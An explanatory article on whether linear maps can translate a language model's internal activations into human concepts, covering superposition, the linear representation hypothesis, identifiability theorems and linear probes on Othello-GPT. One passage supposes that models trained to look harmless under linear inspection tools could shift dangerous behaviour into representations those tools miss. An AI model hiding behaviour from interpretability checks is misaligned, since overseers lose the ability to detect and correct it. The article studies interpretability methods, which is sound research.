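# Ontology translation and sparse autoencoders: can a linear map turn a model's internal representations into human concepts?

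## What would it mean to translate a model's ontology into human concepts?

An *ontology* is the set of concepts and relations that a person or machine uses to describe the world. People use concepts such as "tree", "debt", "illness" and "French sentence". A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, computes with long lists of numbers. Training, which automatically adjusts the network using examples, determines what those numbers stand for, without a programmer deciding it. *Ontology translation* means finding what in one ontology corresponds to the concepts of another. For a network, it means finding what in those numbers corresponds to "tree" or "illness", if anything does.

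One proposal is that a linear map, which multiplies a vector (a list of numbers) by a fixed matrix, can do the translating. Adding a constant vector makes the map affine, but researchers in this field call it linear too. Linear maps are among the simplest mathematical operations, so it is far from obvious that one would be enough.

Developers can ask a model what it believes or which outcomes it favours, but the answer comes from the same system they are trying to check. Translating the model's internal state into human concepts would give them a second source of evidence. It would also let them state a goal or prohibition in human terms and then find the quantity inside the model that those terms describe.

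### Maps between world-models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an early version of the problem, which concerned goals. It imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and must hold a region of space at a given temperature, which it defines through the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new ontology, which may not include them at all, so the agent no longer has the terms in which its programmers wrote the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

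De Blanc's remedy is a map φ from the new ontology to the old one. If a function U assigns a value to every state in the old ontology, then U∘φ assigns a value to every state in the new one by translating it first and then evaluating the result. φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, so with n₀ old states and n₁ new ones it is an n₀ × n₁ matrix. De Blanc looked for this matrix and a second one, from old states to new ones, that would best let each model substitute for the other. Translating a state into the other ontology, predicting the result of an action there, and translating back should give an answer close to the direct prediction. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also agree.

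De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to reach the right-hand end, then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, a simple search program matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. The translated goal was, as hoped, to stand at the right-hand end. He describes the method as ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies.

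His φ is a matrix, so it is linear, but it resembles the modern proposal less than it seems to. It acts on probabilities of states, and someone has already listed the states on both sides, whereas nobody has the second list for a neural network.

Ten years later, alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, posed the problem for a person and an AI. The person might treat "tree" as a basic category, while the AI classifies plants differently and has no native concept of a tree. Or the person might think in terms of rigid objects, while the AI represents small parts that pass from one whole to another. To answer "How many trees are in the garden?" the AI must map the states of its world-model to the states of the person's and answer from the translated state. Such a map discards information. If the AI keeps track of bacteria and the person has never heard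 of them, the translated state includes only the fact that Alice is ill. The map may also be so complicated that training produces a simpler "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the same observations, instead of a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents.

The map is not guaranteed to exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, recall an argument made famous by the philosopher W. V. Quine that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have radically different internals. They then consider two agents that predict the same observations, where the hidden variables in each agent's model fully explain why one part of those observations depends on another. They prove that the first agent can be certain its hidden variable is a function of the second agent's exactly when each part of the observations, taken alone,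 is enough to determine that variable. Temperature is an example. Two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so either chunk reveals it, and once it is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the other. Temperature must therefore be a function of the hidden variables of any agent whose hidden variables explain the link between the chunks. The theorem does not guarantee that this function is linear.

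### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector the model computes at a given layer for a given input is an *activation*. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it received. This running total is called the *residual stream*, and it carries information up the stack. In a small example from Işık's lecture slides (2026), a layer adds a vector for "plays basketball" to the activation if "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present.

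Some layers also contain *neurons*, single coordinates that each pass through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) discusses image classifiers in which some neurons each represent one thing, such as a curve. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where most neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, pieces of program code and proper names. There is even less reason to inspect coordinates one at a time in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply an invertible linear transformation to word vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, which changes every coordinate without changing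 the model's behaviour.

Researchers therefore look at *directions*. A direction is a unit vector v in activation space. The dot product v·h gives the component of an activation h along v, which one can read as a strength. A neuron is the special case of a direction that lies along an axis.

A *concept* is a category or quantity that people name, such as "is a French text" or "latitude". A *feature* is a property of the input that the model itself represents, whether or not people have a name for it. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define features more precisely. If every function of the input counted, "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand counted, the definition would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network may have found but nobody has described yet. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently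 large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular. The choice of definition matters for translation because defining features as human concepts assumes in advance that the model's features can be translated.

### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. In *superposition*, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is active, others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely active together and a nonlinear function can filter out the small errors.

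Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in very small networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment shows that superposition can happen under ordinary training, but Elhage and colleagues say they do not know how much of this carries over to real networks.

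Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, a caution that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a rotation alone can produce them. For example, if "French" lies along (1, 1) and "about dogs" lies along (1, −1), the first neuron rises both for French texts and for texts about dogs, even though the two directions are perpendicular and so don't overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by directions rather than neurons. The directions must overlap, and some decoder (a rule for recovering the features from the activation) must still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

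### Three claims under one name

Let h, a vector in R^d, be the activation at a chosen layer, and let c, a vector in R^k, hold the values of k human concepts for the same input. The first entry of c might be 1 for a French text and 0 for any other; the second might be the latitude of a city that the text mentions. To say that a linear map translates between h and c can then mean any of the following:

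1. *Readout*: for some matrix W and vector b, Wh + b predicts c.
2. *Composition*: h is a weighted sum of concept directions, h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, give or take a constant vector.
3. *Intervention*: replacing h with h + αvᵢ, for some number α, changes concept i in the model's output as though the input itself had changed, and leaves the other concepts alone.

The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* identifies at least three distinct things that researchers have studied under the name "linear representation", so readers need to check which one an author means. Some can hold when others fail, as even a two-dimensional example shows.

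Suppose that a model reads book reviews, that the concept c is the reviewer's attitude, from −1 (hostile) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (admiring), and that the activation is h = (c, c²). Readout is perfect, because with W = (1, 0) and b = 0, Wh + b equals c for every review. Composition with this one concept fails, because it requires all activations to lie on a straight line along some direction v, and hostile, neutral and admiring reviews sit at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are not on one line. Intervention may also fail. Adding (1, 0) to a neutral review's activation gives (1, 0), which the readout scores as fully admiring, but no actual review produces that vector, so we don't know how it will affect the later layers.

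A defender of composition can count "strength of feeling", c², as a second concept with the direction (0, 1), which makes h a weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. This is a limitation for translation, because the list of human concepts is supposed to come from people, and this concept was added to fit the model's geometry.

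Linear composition can also hold when linear readout fails. For example, one feature might increase a single number while another decreases it. Shi and colleagues report that, as two such features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, base their whole analysis on the difference between storing features linearly and being able to read them linearly.

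Even where both hold, the direction for reading a concept need not be the direction for writing it. Garg and colleagues put "happy" along (1, 0) and "cat" along (1/2, √3/2). The vector that reads "cat" without any error from "happy" is (0, 2/√3), and the one that reads "happy" without any error from "cat" is (1, −1/√3). If an experimenter adds the vector that reads "cat" to make the model's state more cat-like, the cat score rises by 4/3, but the happy score also falls by 2/3, which the experimenter did not intend.

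The gap between readout and intervention also arises because a linear map may recover a concept from h that no later layer uses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between forming a representation and using it. The survey also discusses a 2024 proof by Park and colleagues that measuring a concept and intervening on it agree under a suitable choice of geometry. However, the proof covers only the last layer, while most experiments study middle layers.

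### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that models represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Smith (2024) pointed out in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that the hypothesis is ambiguous about how many features are directions. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are.

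Smith considered the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because many examples do not establish a universal claim. In a later review of the essay, Smith suggested that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong", and added that the strong view, once extremely widespread among interpretability researchers, had become much less so. Lee and colleagues object that hardly anything could refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that a feature which turns out not to be linear was never among the "some" it covers. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data each time instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true in general.

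The two forms support different kinds of checks on a model. Monitoring for one concept, such as deception, only requires that the concept have a usable direction. A full audit, which lists every feature and looks for dangerous ones, requires the strong form. It also requires that each direction mean something to a person who looks at it in isolation, which Smith treats as a separate assumption. That assumption could fail even if a network represented everything linearly, because many of its directions could be like the counter in a program loop, which has a definite role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output.

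A weighted sum of concepts also leaves out the relations between them, which are part of an ontology. For example, a sum that contains "dog", "man" and "bites" doesn't show who bit whom. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) questions more generally whether a network can manage with just a bag of items, since most computer programs need more complex data structures.

### Does a network have an ontology at all?

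Some alignment researchers object to the word "ontology" because, they argue, it assumes that thinking happens in two stages, in which a system first sorts its input into categories and then reasons about the categories. On this view, the system computes F(x) = R(O(x)), where O turns the input x into a description and R turns the description into an output through something resembling symbolic reasoning. People find this natural because their own thinking feels that way, but that feeling is poor evidence about networks and perhaps not very good evidence about people. A network might go on filtering and recombining its data up to the last layer, with no point at which description ends and reasoning begins. Alternatively, any layer might serve as the dividing point, with the layers up to it called O and the rest called R. Each choice would then give its own ontology, and these ontologies might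 not agree.

One reply is that the two-stage picture is only a simplified example, and that "ontology" mostly refers to how a system divides its model of the world into separate things. Another is that any system that can tell one thing from another has an ontology, even a sensor that switches a voltage when the light is bright enough. The second reply succeeds only by making the term too broad to be useful. The first seems right, but it leaves open whether a given network divides its model in a way that anyone could write down.

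Smith supports this point with a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An explicit representation is an identifiable item that stands for something, like a cell in a spreadsheet. A tacit one is only a disposition to behave in a certain way. A chess program may move its knights correctly in every game without containing anything that stands for the rule about knights, because the rule is implicit in many small mechanisms acting together. This isn't a problem for readout, since the claim that Wh + b predicts c requires a layer, a concept and some data, but no theory of thinking. It is a more serious problem for the hope of a complete translation. If a model's goals are tacit, there may be no direction that represents them, and a faithful translation of every feature in the network could still leave them out.

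## Why might a linear map be enough?

A network applies nonlinear functions at every layer, so it isn't obvious that a matrix can recover human concepts from its activations. The idea that it can became popular because of a surprising observation about words. Mathematical arguments came later, and they prove less than people sometimes suppose.

### Word analogies

In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig studied the vectors a language model had learned for single words. They found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". This suggests that the model represents gender as a fixed displacement from any masculine word to its feminine counterpart.

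Researchers tested this observation with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" They take the vector for b, subtract the vector for a, add the vector for c, and choose the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly scored 75% on such tests. On BATS, a larger benchmark that Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016, its accuracy fell below 30%, so the king and queen example, though real, is a poor guide to how often such arithmetic works.

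Similar arithmetic appears in image networks. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) computed a network's vectors for a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The first two vectors added up to roughly the third. Over ten further examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), whereas adding the raw pixels gave no such match (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples is a small sample, but the contrast with pixels means that the network's processing created the additivity.

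### What the output layer requires

Part of the answer is simple algebra. A language model ends by turning its last activation h into a probability for every possible next token. It stores a vector u_y for each token y, takes the dot product h·u_y as that token's score, and converts the scores to probabilities with a function called the *softmax*:

P(y | x) = exp(h·u_y) / Σ exp(h·u_y′),

where x is the text so far and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Dividing the probability of one token by that of another cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm removes the exponentials:

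log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = h·(u_queen − u_king).

The log-odds of "queen" versus "king" are therefore linear in h. If the right-hand side equals 2, "queen" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "king". Adding a vector to h that raises the right-hand side by 1 multiplies the odds by e ≈ 2.7, whatever the text was.

If a model with a softmax output expresses a concept by choosing between two words, its last layer must have a linear readout of that choice, even if the model is untrained. However, the readout shows only what the model is about to write. If a model is about to answer "no" although its earlier layers represent the answer as "yes", the readout will indicate "no", which is of little use to someone who wants evidence beyond the model's answer.

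The algebra also gives a separate direction for each pair of words. A general concept of gender requires u_queen − u_king to be parallel to u_woman − u_man, but the algebra doesn't guarantee this.

### Angles that the model does not fix

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) tried to put these pairwise directions into a common geometry, but a model's outputs don't determine the angles between its vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short explanation. Suppose we replace every token vector u_y with A(u_y − k) and replace h with A⁻ᵀh, where A is any invertible matrix, A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse, and k is any constant vector. The new dot product is h·u_y − h·k. Since h·k is the same for every token, it cancels in the softmax. The probabilities therefore stay the same, even though the angles between the token vectors can change greatly.

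Because of the same freedom, reading a concept from activations and writing one into them require different kinds of vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if one multiplies the activations by A, a steering vector must also be multiplied by A, while a linear probe's weights must be multiplied by A⁻ᵀ to give the same reading. Both are stored as lists of d numbers, but comparing them only makes sense after choosing an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

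Park and colleagues proposed a *causal inner product*, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are perpendicular. The same direction can then be used both to read a concept and to change it in the output. In LLaMA-2 7B, an openly available language model from Meta, they found directions for several concepts, including gender, English to French, and country to capital. These were close to perpendicular where the theory predicted it. They did not find a direction for the relation between a part and its whole.

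Critics replied that near-perpendicularity easily arises by chance. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size. LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical cosine is about 1/64, and two vectors unrelated to any concept will look almost perpendicular. Lee and colleagues also cite a finding that whitening, which rescales vectors so that their spread is equal in all directions, can make random vectors almost perpendicular too.

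Park and colleagues later proposed a sharper test, in which the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". They found a cosine near zero between the two. But comparing this with the result for a random vector r in place of "animal" gives little evidence for the theory. If m is the vector for "mammal", then m·r ≈ 0, so (m − r)·r ≈ −‖r‖², which is nonzero whether or not the theory is right.

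The objection removes much of the evidence that the theorem's geometry describes real concepts, though the theorem still holds. Parallel vectors are better evidence than perpendicular ones, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost never parallel.

### How training might line up the pairs

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, asked why word pairs that differ in the same concept should have parallel vector differences. They modelled language as a list of yes-or-no concepts, some of which a text settles and others it leaves open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not its gender. Each complete list of answers corresponds to a different next word.

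Suppose first that the odds of female against male are the same whatever the other concepts are, and that the model has learned these odds. Then h·(u_queen − u_king) and h·(u_woman − u_man) equal the same constant for every text that leaves gender open. The two vector differences can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to all those activations, and they are parallel if we ignore these directions. The assumption holds for statistically independent concepts, but it often fails in ordinary language because the odds of a feminine word depend on what else the text is about. Jiang and colleagues call the condition stringent.

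Their main argument doesn't depend on it and is based on how models learn. Training uses *gradient descent*, a long series of small adjustments that each lower a measure of error. For language models this measure is *cross-entropy*, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the word that actually came next. If the text makes it certain that the next word is feminine, "king" should have probability zero. A softmax can bring that probability close to zero but never to exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of "queen" and "king" further apart.

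Let w₁ be the activation for a text that settles only "female", w₀ the activation for one that settles only "male", and v the difference between the feminine and the masculine word vector in some pair. The part of the error that concerns this pair is

exp(−w₁·v) + exp(w₀·v).

Lowering this error means finding a v that separates w₁ from w₀. An earlier result in optimisation theory shows that gradient descent on such an error turns v towards the direction that separates the two activations by the widest margin. That direction depends only on w₁ and w₀, which the pairs "king"/"queen" and "man"/"woman" share, so the differences within the two pairs end up pointing the same way. If the activations are trained as well, starting from perpendicular vectors of equal length, w₁ − w₀ also turns towards this direction. The directions for reading and writing a concept then align in the model's ordinary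 geometry, without anyone having to choose a special inner product.

The proof covers only part of the training problem, with two contexts and unlimited training time, so Jiang and colleagues also simulated the fuller problem with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions as concepts. The average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, even though they drew the dependencies between concepts at random. Different concepts also became nearly perpendicular whether or not they were related, so a right angle is also weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated.

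LLaMA-2 fitted the theory less well. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of French and Spanish sentences with the same meaning, averaged the difference between their activations, and compared the resulting direction with 27 concept directions derived from word pairs. It matched related language concepts better than the others, as they had predicted, but the cosine similarities were all below 0.4. They regard this partial alignment as strong support. The ranking does support them, but the low cosines suggest that real concepts are a good deal messier than in the theory, and they concede that an abstract concept may not fit in one dimension.

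### Two models that predict alike

A separate line of theory starts from the statistical question of how much two models' internal representations can differ if the models make the same predictions. A representation is *identifiable* if the predictions determine it, and *linearly identifiable* if they determine it up to multiplication by an invertible matrix.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove linear identifiability for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. The proof reuses the log-odds. Take two models with M dimensions in the last layer, and write h and h′ for their activations on the same text. Since the models agree on all probabilities, they agree on the log-odds of any two tokens a and b:

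(u_a − u_b)·h = (u′_a − u′_b)·h′.

Take M such pairs of tokens, and put the differences side by side as the columns of two matrices L and L′. This gives Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′. If both matrices are invertible, h′ = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀh, and the matrix in front of h is the same for every text. The *diversity condition* is the assumption that there are M pairs for which both matrices are invertible. It requires at least M + 1 tokens, and a language model usually has far more tokens than dimensions.

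The result holds however nonlinear the earlier layers are, and even if the two models have quite different designs. A matrix still translates one model's last layer into the other's. So Quine's worry from the previous section, that two systems could agree on every prediction and share nothing inside, cannot be fully true at this layer. Real models never agree exactly, but Roeder and colleagues report that separately trained models come closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training.

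Both sides of this translation are networks. To bring in human concepts, a theorem has to make assumptions about where the data come from. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of hidden discrete concepts c generates both the text x and the next token, and that the model predicts perfectly. They add the diversity condition and require the text and next token together to come close to determining the concepts. They also require that the tokens used in the proof differ little in what each reveals about the concepts on its own. Under these conditions,

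h ≈ A·[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b.

The bracket is a list of log-probabilities, one for each possible combination of concept values. When a text is likely to be French, formal and about law, the entries for combinations that include all three have high values.

That list is very long, since twenty yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A maps it to a few thousand dimensions, so in general A can't be inverted to recover the list. Recovery is more feasible if the concepts are independent given the text, because the logarithm of a joint probability is then a sum with one term per concept. Liu and colleagues also derive a weaker result. If two texts differ in a single yes-or-no concept and each text nearly determines its concepts, the activations differ along a direction that belongs to that concept, and a linear probe can tell the texts apart.

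They tested this on the same 27 concepts. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the paired activations and trained a linear classifier on the pairs. They then took the dot product of every difference with every classifier's weights. The products formed approximately an identity matrix, with values near 1 for matching concepts and near 0 for the rest. This is consistent with the theorem but is a weak test of it, because a classifier trained to separate certain pairs will tend to point along their difference, and unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular by default, as we saw earlier.

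The proof also doesn't require c to be a list of human concepts. Liu and colleagues call the variables human-interpretable, but the proof would apply to any discrete variables that generated the text, including ones no person has thought of.

For image classifiers, Klindt and colleagues draw on a similar theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024). It assumes that hidden variables, which lie on a sphere and cluster by class, generate the images, and that training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy. The map from the hidden variables to the network's last activation is then linear, even though the maps from variables to image and from image to activation are each nonlinear. The theorem also assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables. Klindt and colleagues want to use the result for networks with superposition, which they acknowledge breaks this assumption.

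### Which directions are the concepts?

Even if every assumption holds and a network recovers the true variables "up to a linear transformation", a translator still has to find the direction that represents each variable. For example, let e be 1 if a picture contains an elephant and b be 1 if it contains a ball. A network with activation (e, b) and one with activation (e + b, e − 2b) have both recovered the variables up to a linear transformation. In the second network, the first coordinate responds equally to elephants and balls, and neither coordinate represents elephants alone. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these networks. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the unknown transformation is a matrix with nearly 17 million entries.

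Yao and colleagues explain which conclusions linear identifiability can support. An invertible linear transformation preserves whether points lie on one line and how many dimensions a subspace has, but not lengths or angles. A researcher who reports that two features have a cosine similarity of 0.8 is therefore assuming more than linear identifiability provides.

With labelled examples, we can find a linear map for one concept at a time. Given enough pictures marked "elephant" or "no elephant", a regression on the second network's activations will find the weights (2/3, 1/3), which recover e exactly. The identifiability theorems support this approach by giving conditions under which suitable weights exist. They help much less with discovering concepts from the activations without labels.

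Finding concepts without labels requires a further assumption. Klindt and colleagues assume that the true variables are sparse and that people find each one easier to interpret than a mixture of several. Yao and colleagues note that with a penalty on the activity of each coordinate, the variables can no longer be mixed, only reordered or flipped in sign. Sparse autoencoders rely on such a penalty. Whether the sparsest description is also the one people would recognise is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues leave unmixing the representation into individual concepts to future work.

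### Are networks almost linear inside?

A bolder conjecture, which started a debate among alignment researchers in 2023, was that networks are almost completely linear on the inside, so anyone who found the right directions could read, amplify, remove and combine a model's concepts at will. On this view, a nonlinear encoder maps the input into a space where addition and scaling make sense, and a nonlinear decoder maps the result to the output. The network's output is still a nonlinear function of its input, since otherwise a plain regression could do the same job.

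Evidence for linearity comes from both image generators and language models. Some image generators' internal representations have directions for "wearing sunglasses" and "long hair". Stable Diffusion users merge models by taking weighted averages of their weights, and the merged models work. Small linear edits to a language model's weights can change what it reports as fact, and linear probes can extract a fair amount of information from a model's internal representations. To explain this linearity, defenders suggested that training favours simple solutions, that additive representations generalise well, and that networks use nearly linear activation functions such as the ReLU because strongly nonlinear ones are hard to train.

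This evidence mixes different kinds of linearity. The function y = wx² is linear in the weight w but nonlinear in the input x. One participant in the debate used this distinction to argue that nonlinear activation functions don't rule out linearity in the weights. But the success of weight averaging is evidence about how a network depends on its weights, and much weaker evidence about whether its activations represent concepts as directions. Defenders of the conjecture had also appealed to a theory of extremely wide networks, in which training moves each weight so little that a linear approximation is good enough. One reply was that inner neurons in this limit never learn new features, as they do in real networks. The conjecture's proponent agreed that the explanation was bad in its specifics.

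One sceptic said the conjecture doesn't follow from anything on the list, and proposed testing directly whether f(x + y) is close to f(x) + f(y) for a trained network f. Defenders replied that this tests the wrong function, because the conjecture is about adding concepts, and adding two photographs pixel by pixel usually gives a double exposure. The example of the elephant and the pink ball is closer to a fair test.

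The most troubling objection is that researchers may find linear structure because they look for little else, since they know linear algebra better than almost any other tool. The proponent had already listed this as a possible explanation. If developers also trained models to look harmless when examined with linear tools, dangerous behaviour might shift to nonlinear representations that those tools miss. The proponent guessed that networks are about 90% linear in their features and called the number completely uncalibrated. The evidence supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, but it can't be used to estimate how much of a network is nonlinear.

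### Proofs for one layer, evidence from others

The theorems about the softmax, gradient descent and identifiability all concern the last layer, where h affects the output only through dot products. A middle layer's activation must first pass through the later layers. If F is the function those layers compute, the log-odds are F(h)·(u_a − u_b), and F is nonlinear. The middle layer's representation could be distorted nonlinearly without changing any predictions, if the later layers were flexible enough to undo the distortion. The predictions alone therefore cannot guarantee that a middle layer's representation is linear.

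Yet in the experiments surveyed by Lee and colleagues, linear structure is clearest in middle layers. For sentiment and toxic language, linear probes and steering work best around the middle of the network and get worse towards the end. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied six properties, including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in a 28-layer model and got the best results at the fifteenth layer. Nonlinear representations appeared most often in the last layer, although theory gives the best reason to expect linear ones there.

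This mismatch is not quite a contradiction, because the proofs concern the choice of the next word, and a property such as sycophancy seldom comes down to one word. But it does mean that a researcher who fits a linear probe to layer 15 cannot cite Park or Jiang to explain why the probe should work.

Lee and colleagues note that some of the algebra carries over to any layer. If one measures a feature as h·v and then adds αv to the activation h, the measurement becomes h·v + α‖v‖², so the intervention raises it by a predictable amount. But this is also true of a random v, so the formula doesn't show that later layers respond to the change.

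Henighan and Olah (2023) suggested that networks may tend to store information in forms that take little computation to retrieve. This is plausible for middle layers, because the components in later layers begin by multiplying the activation by a matrix, and one multiplication is enough to pick out a concept that lies along a direction. Lee and colleagues consider the idea largely speculative. Another proposal ties linear relations to how often words occur together in the training text. Neither proposal explains in general why one concept has a direction at a given layer while another does not, so researchers still have to fit a map for each concept and test it.

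## What do maps fitted to human labels show?

Researchers usually find a linear map for a human concept by labeling examples and fitting the map to those labels. The fitted map is called a *linear probe*, and much of the evidence for linear representations comes from these probes.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs a network with fixed weights on many inputs and records the activation h at one layer and the concept's value for each input. For a quantity such as latitude, the probe predicts Wh + b, and training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error. For a category, Wh + b contains one score for each possible value. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and training reduces the cross-entropy, as when training a language model to predict the next token.

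Researchers score a probe on examples left out of its training. For categories, the score is usually the percentage of correct answers. For quantities, it is often R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. Neither score means much alone. If 90% of the texts in a sample are English, a probe that always outputs "English" is 90% accurate. Researchers therefore compare a probe with the best constant guess and with a probe fitted to an untrained network with random weights, whose score can't depend on anything the network learned.

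A probe need not be linear, but a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda gives the extreme case of a large network used as the probe, which could recover the raw input from the activation and compute the answer from scratch. A linear probe can compute much less on its own, so its success tells us more about the activation.

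### Othello

The best-known dispute about probing concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can change discs far from it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the moves of 20 million random legal Othello games. Each move was a token that stood for a tile, and the network received no information about the board, the colours or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained network. They also trained a network without any of the games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still only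 0.02%, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were 77–80% accurate, depending on the layer, which was only a little better than the 71–73% they reached on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reached 98%, but stayed below 75% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network has a nonlinear representation of the board.

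Nanda suspected that the network used a simpler representation. He noticed a neuron that responded on odd moves when tile D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. In random games the network predicts moves for both sides, so perhaps it represented whose disc was on a tile rather than the disc's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) fitted new linear probes to Li's network with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. These probes were 99% accurate by the fourth layer. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own network and got almost the same result.

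| Accuracy, lowest to highest layer score | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 77–80% | 62–75% | 75–76% |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 89–98% | 63–99% | – |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | – | 91–99.6% | 91–99.5% |

The two teams' figures don't agree perfectly. Nanda and colleagues report only 34–37% accuracy for linear probes on an untrained network. Always guessing "empty" scores 53% in Li's data, so the teams can't have measured the untrained-network baseline the same way. But the contrast between the two sets of labels is far larger than these discrepancies.

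The linear black-or-white probes seem to have stuck at about 75% because they picked up whether a tile was occupied but almost nothing about its colour. Li and colleagues point out that occupancy is a linear function of the list of moves, since a tile stays occupied once someone has played there. About 53% of tiles are empty, so a probe that always recognised an empty tile and guessed the colour of the other 47% at random would score 53 + 23.5 = 76.5%.

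### Why "black" is not linear when "mine" is

For an occupied tile, let s be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then m = s·t is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". For example, a black disc on White's turn has m = (+1)(−1) = −1. Since t² = 1, multiplying both sides of m = s·t by t gives s = m·t.

Suppose the network's activation has one direction for m and another for t. A linear readout of colour would have the form am + bt + c, and it would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black if m = t = 1 or m = t = −1. The readout gives a + b + c in the first case and −a − b + c in the second. These average to c, so c must be positive. A disc is white if m = 1 and t = −1, or the reverse. The readout then gives a − b + c or −a + b + c, which also average to c, so c must be negative. No choice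 of a, b and c meets both requirements, even though the activation contains everything needed to work out the colour. A nonlinear probe only has to multiply m and t, and Nanda guesses that Li's probes did something equivalent.

The problem disappears if t is fixed, because colour then equals either m or −m. Nanda found that a black-or-white probe trained only on odd moves was almost perfect on those moves and worked reasonably well on even moves if he reversed its answers.

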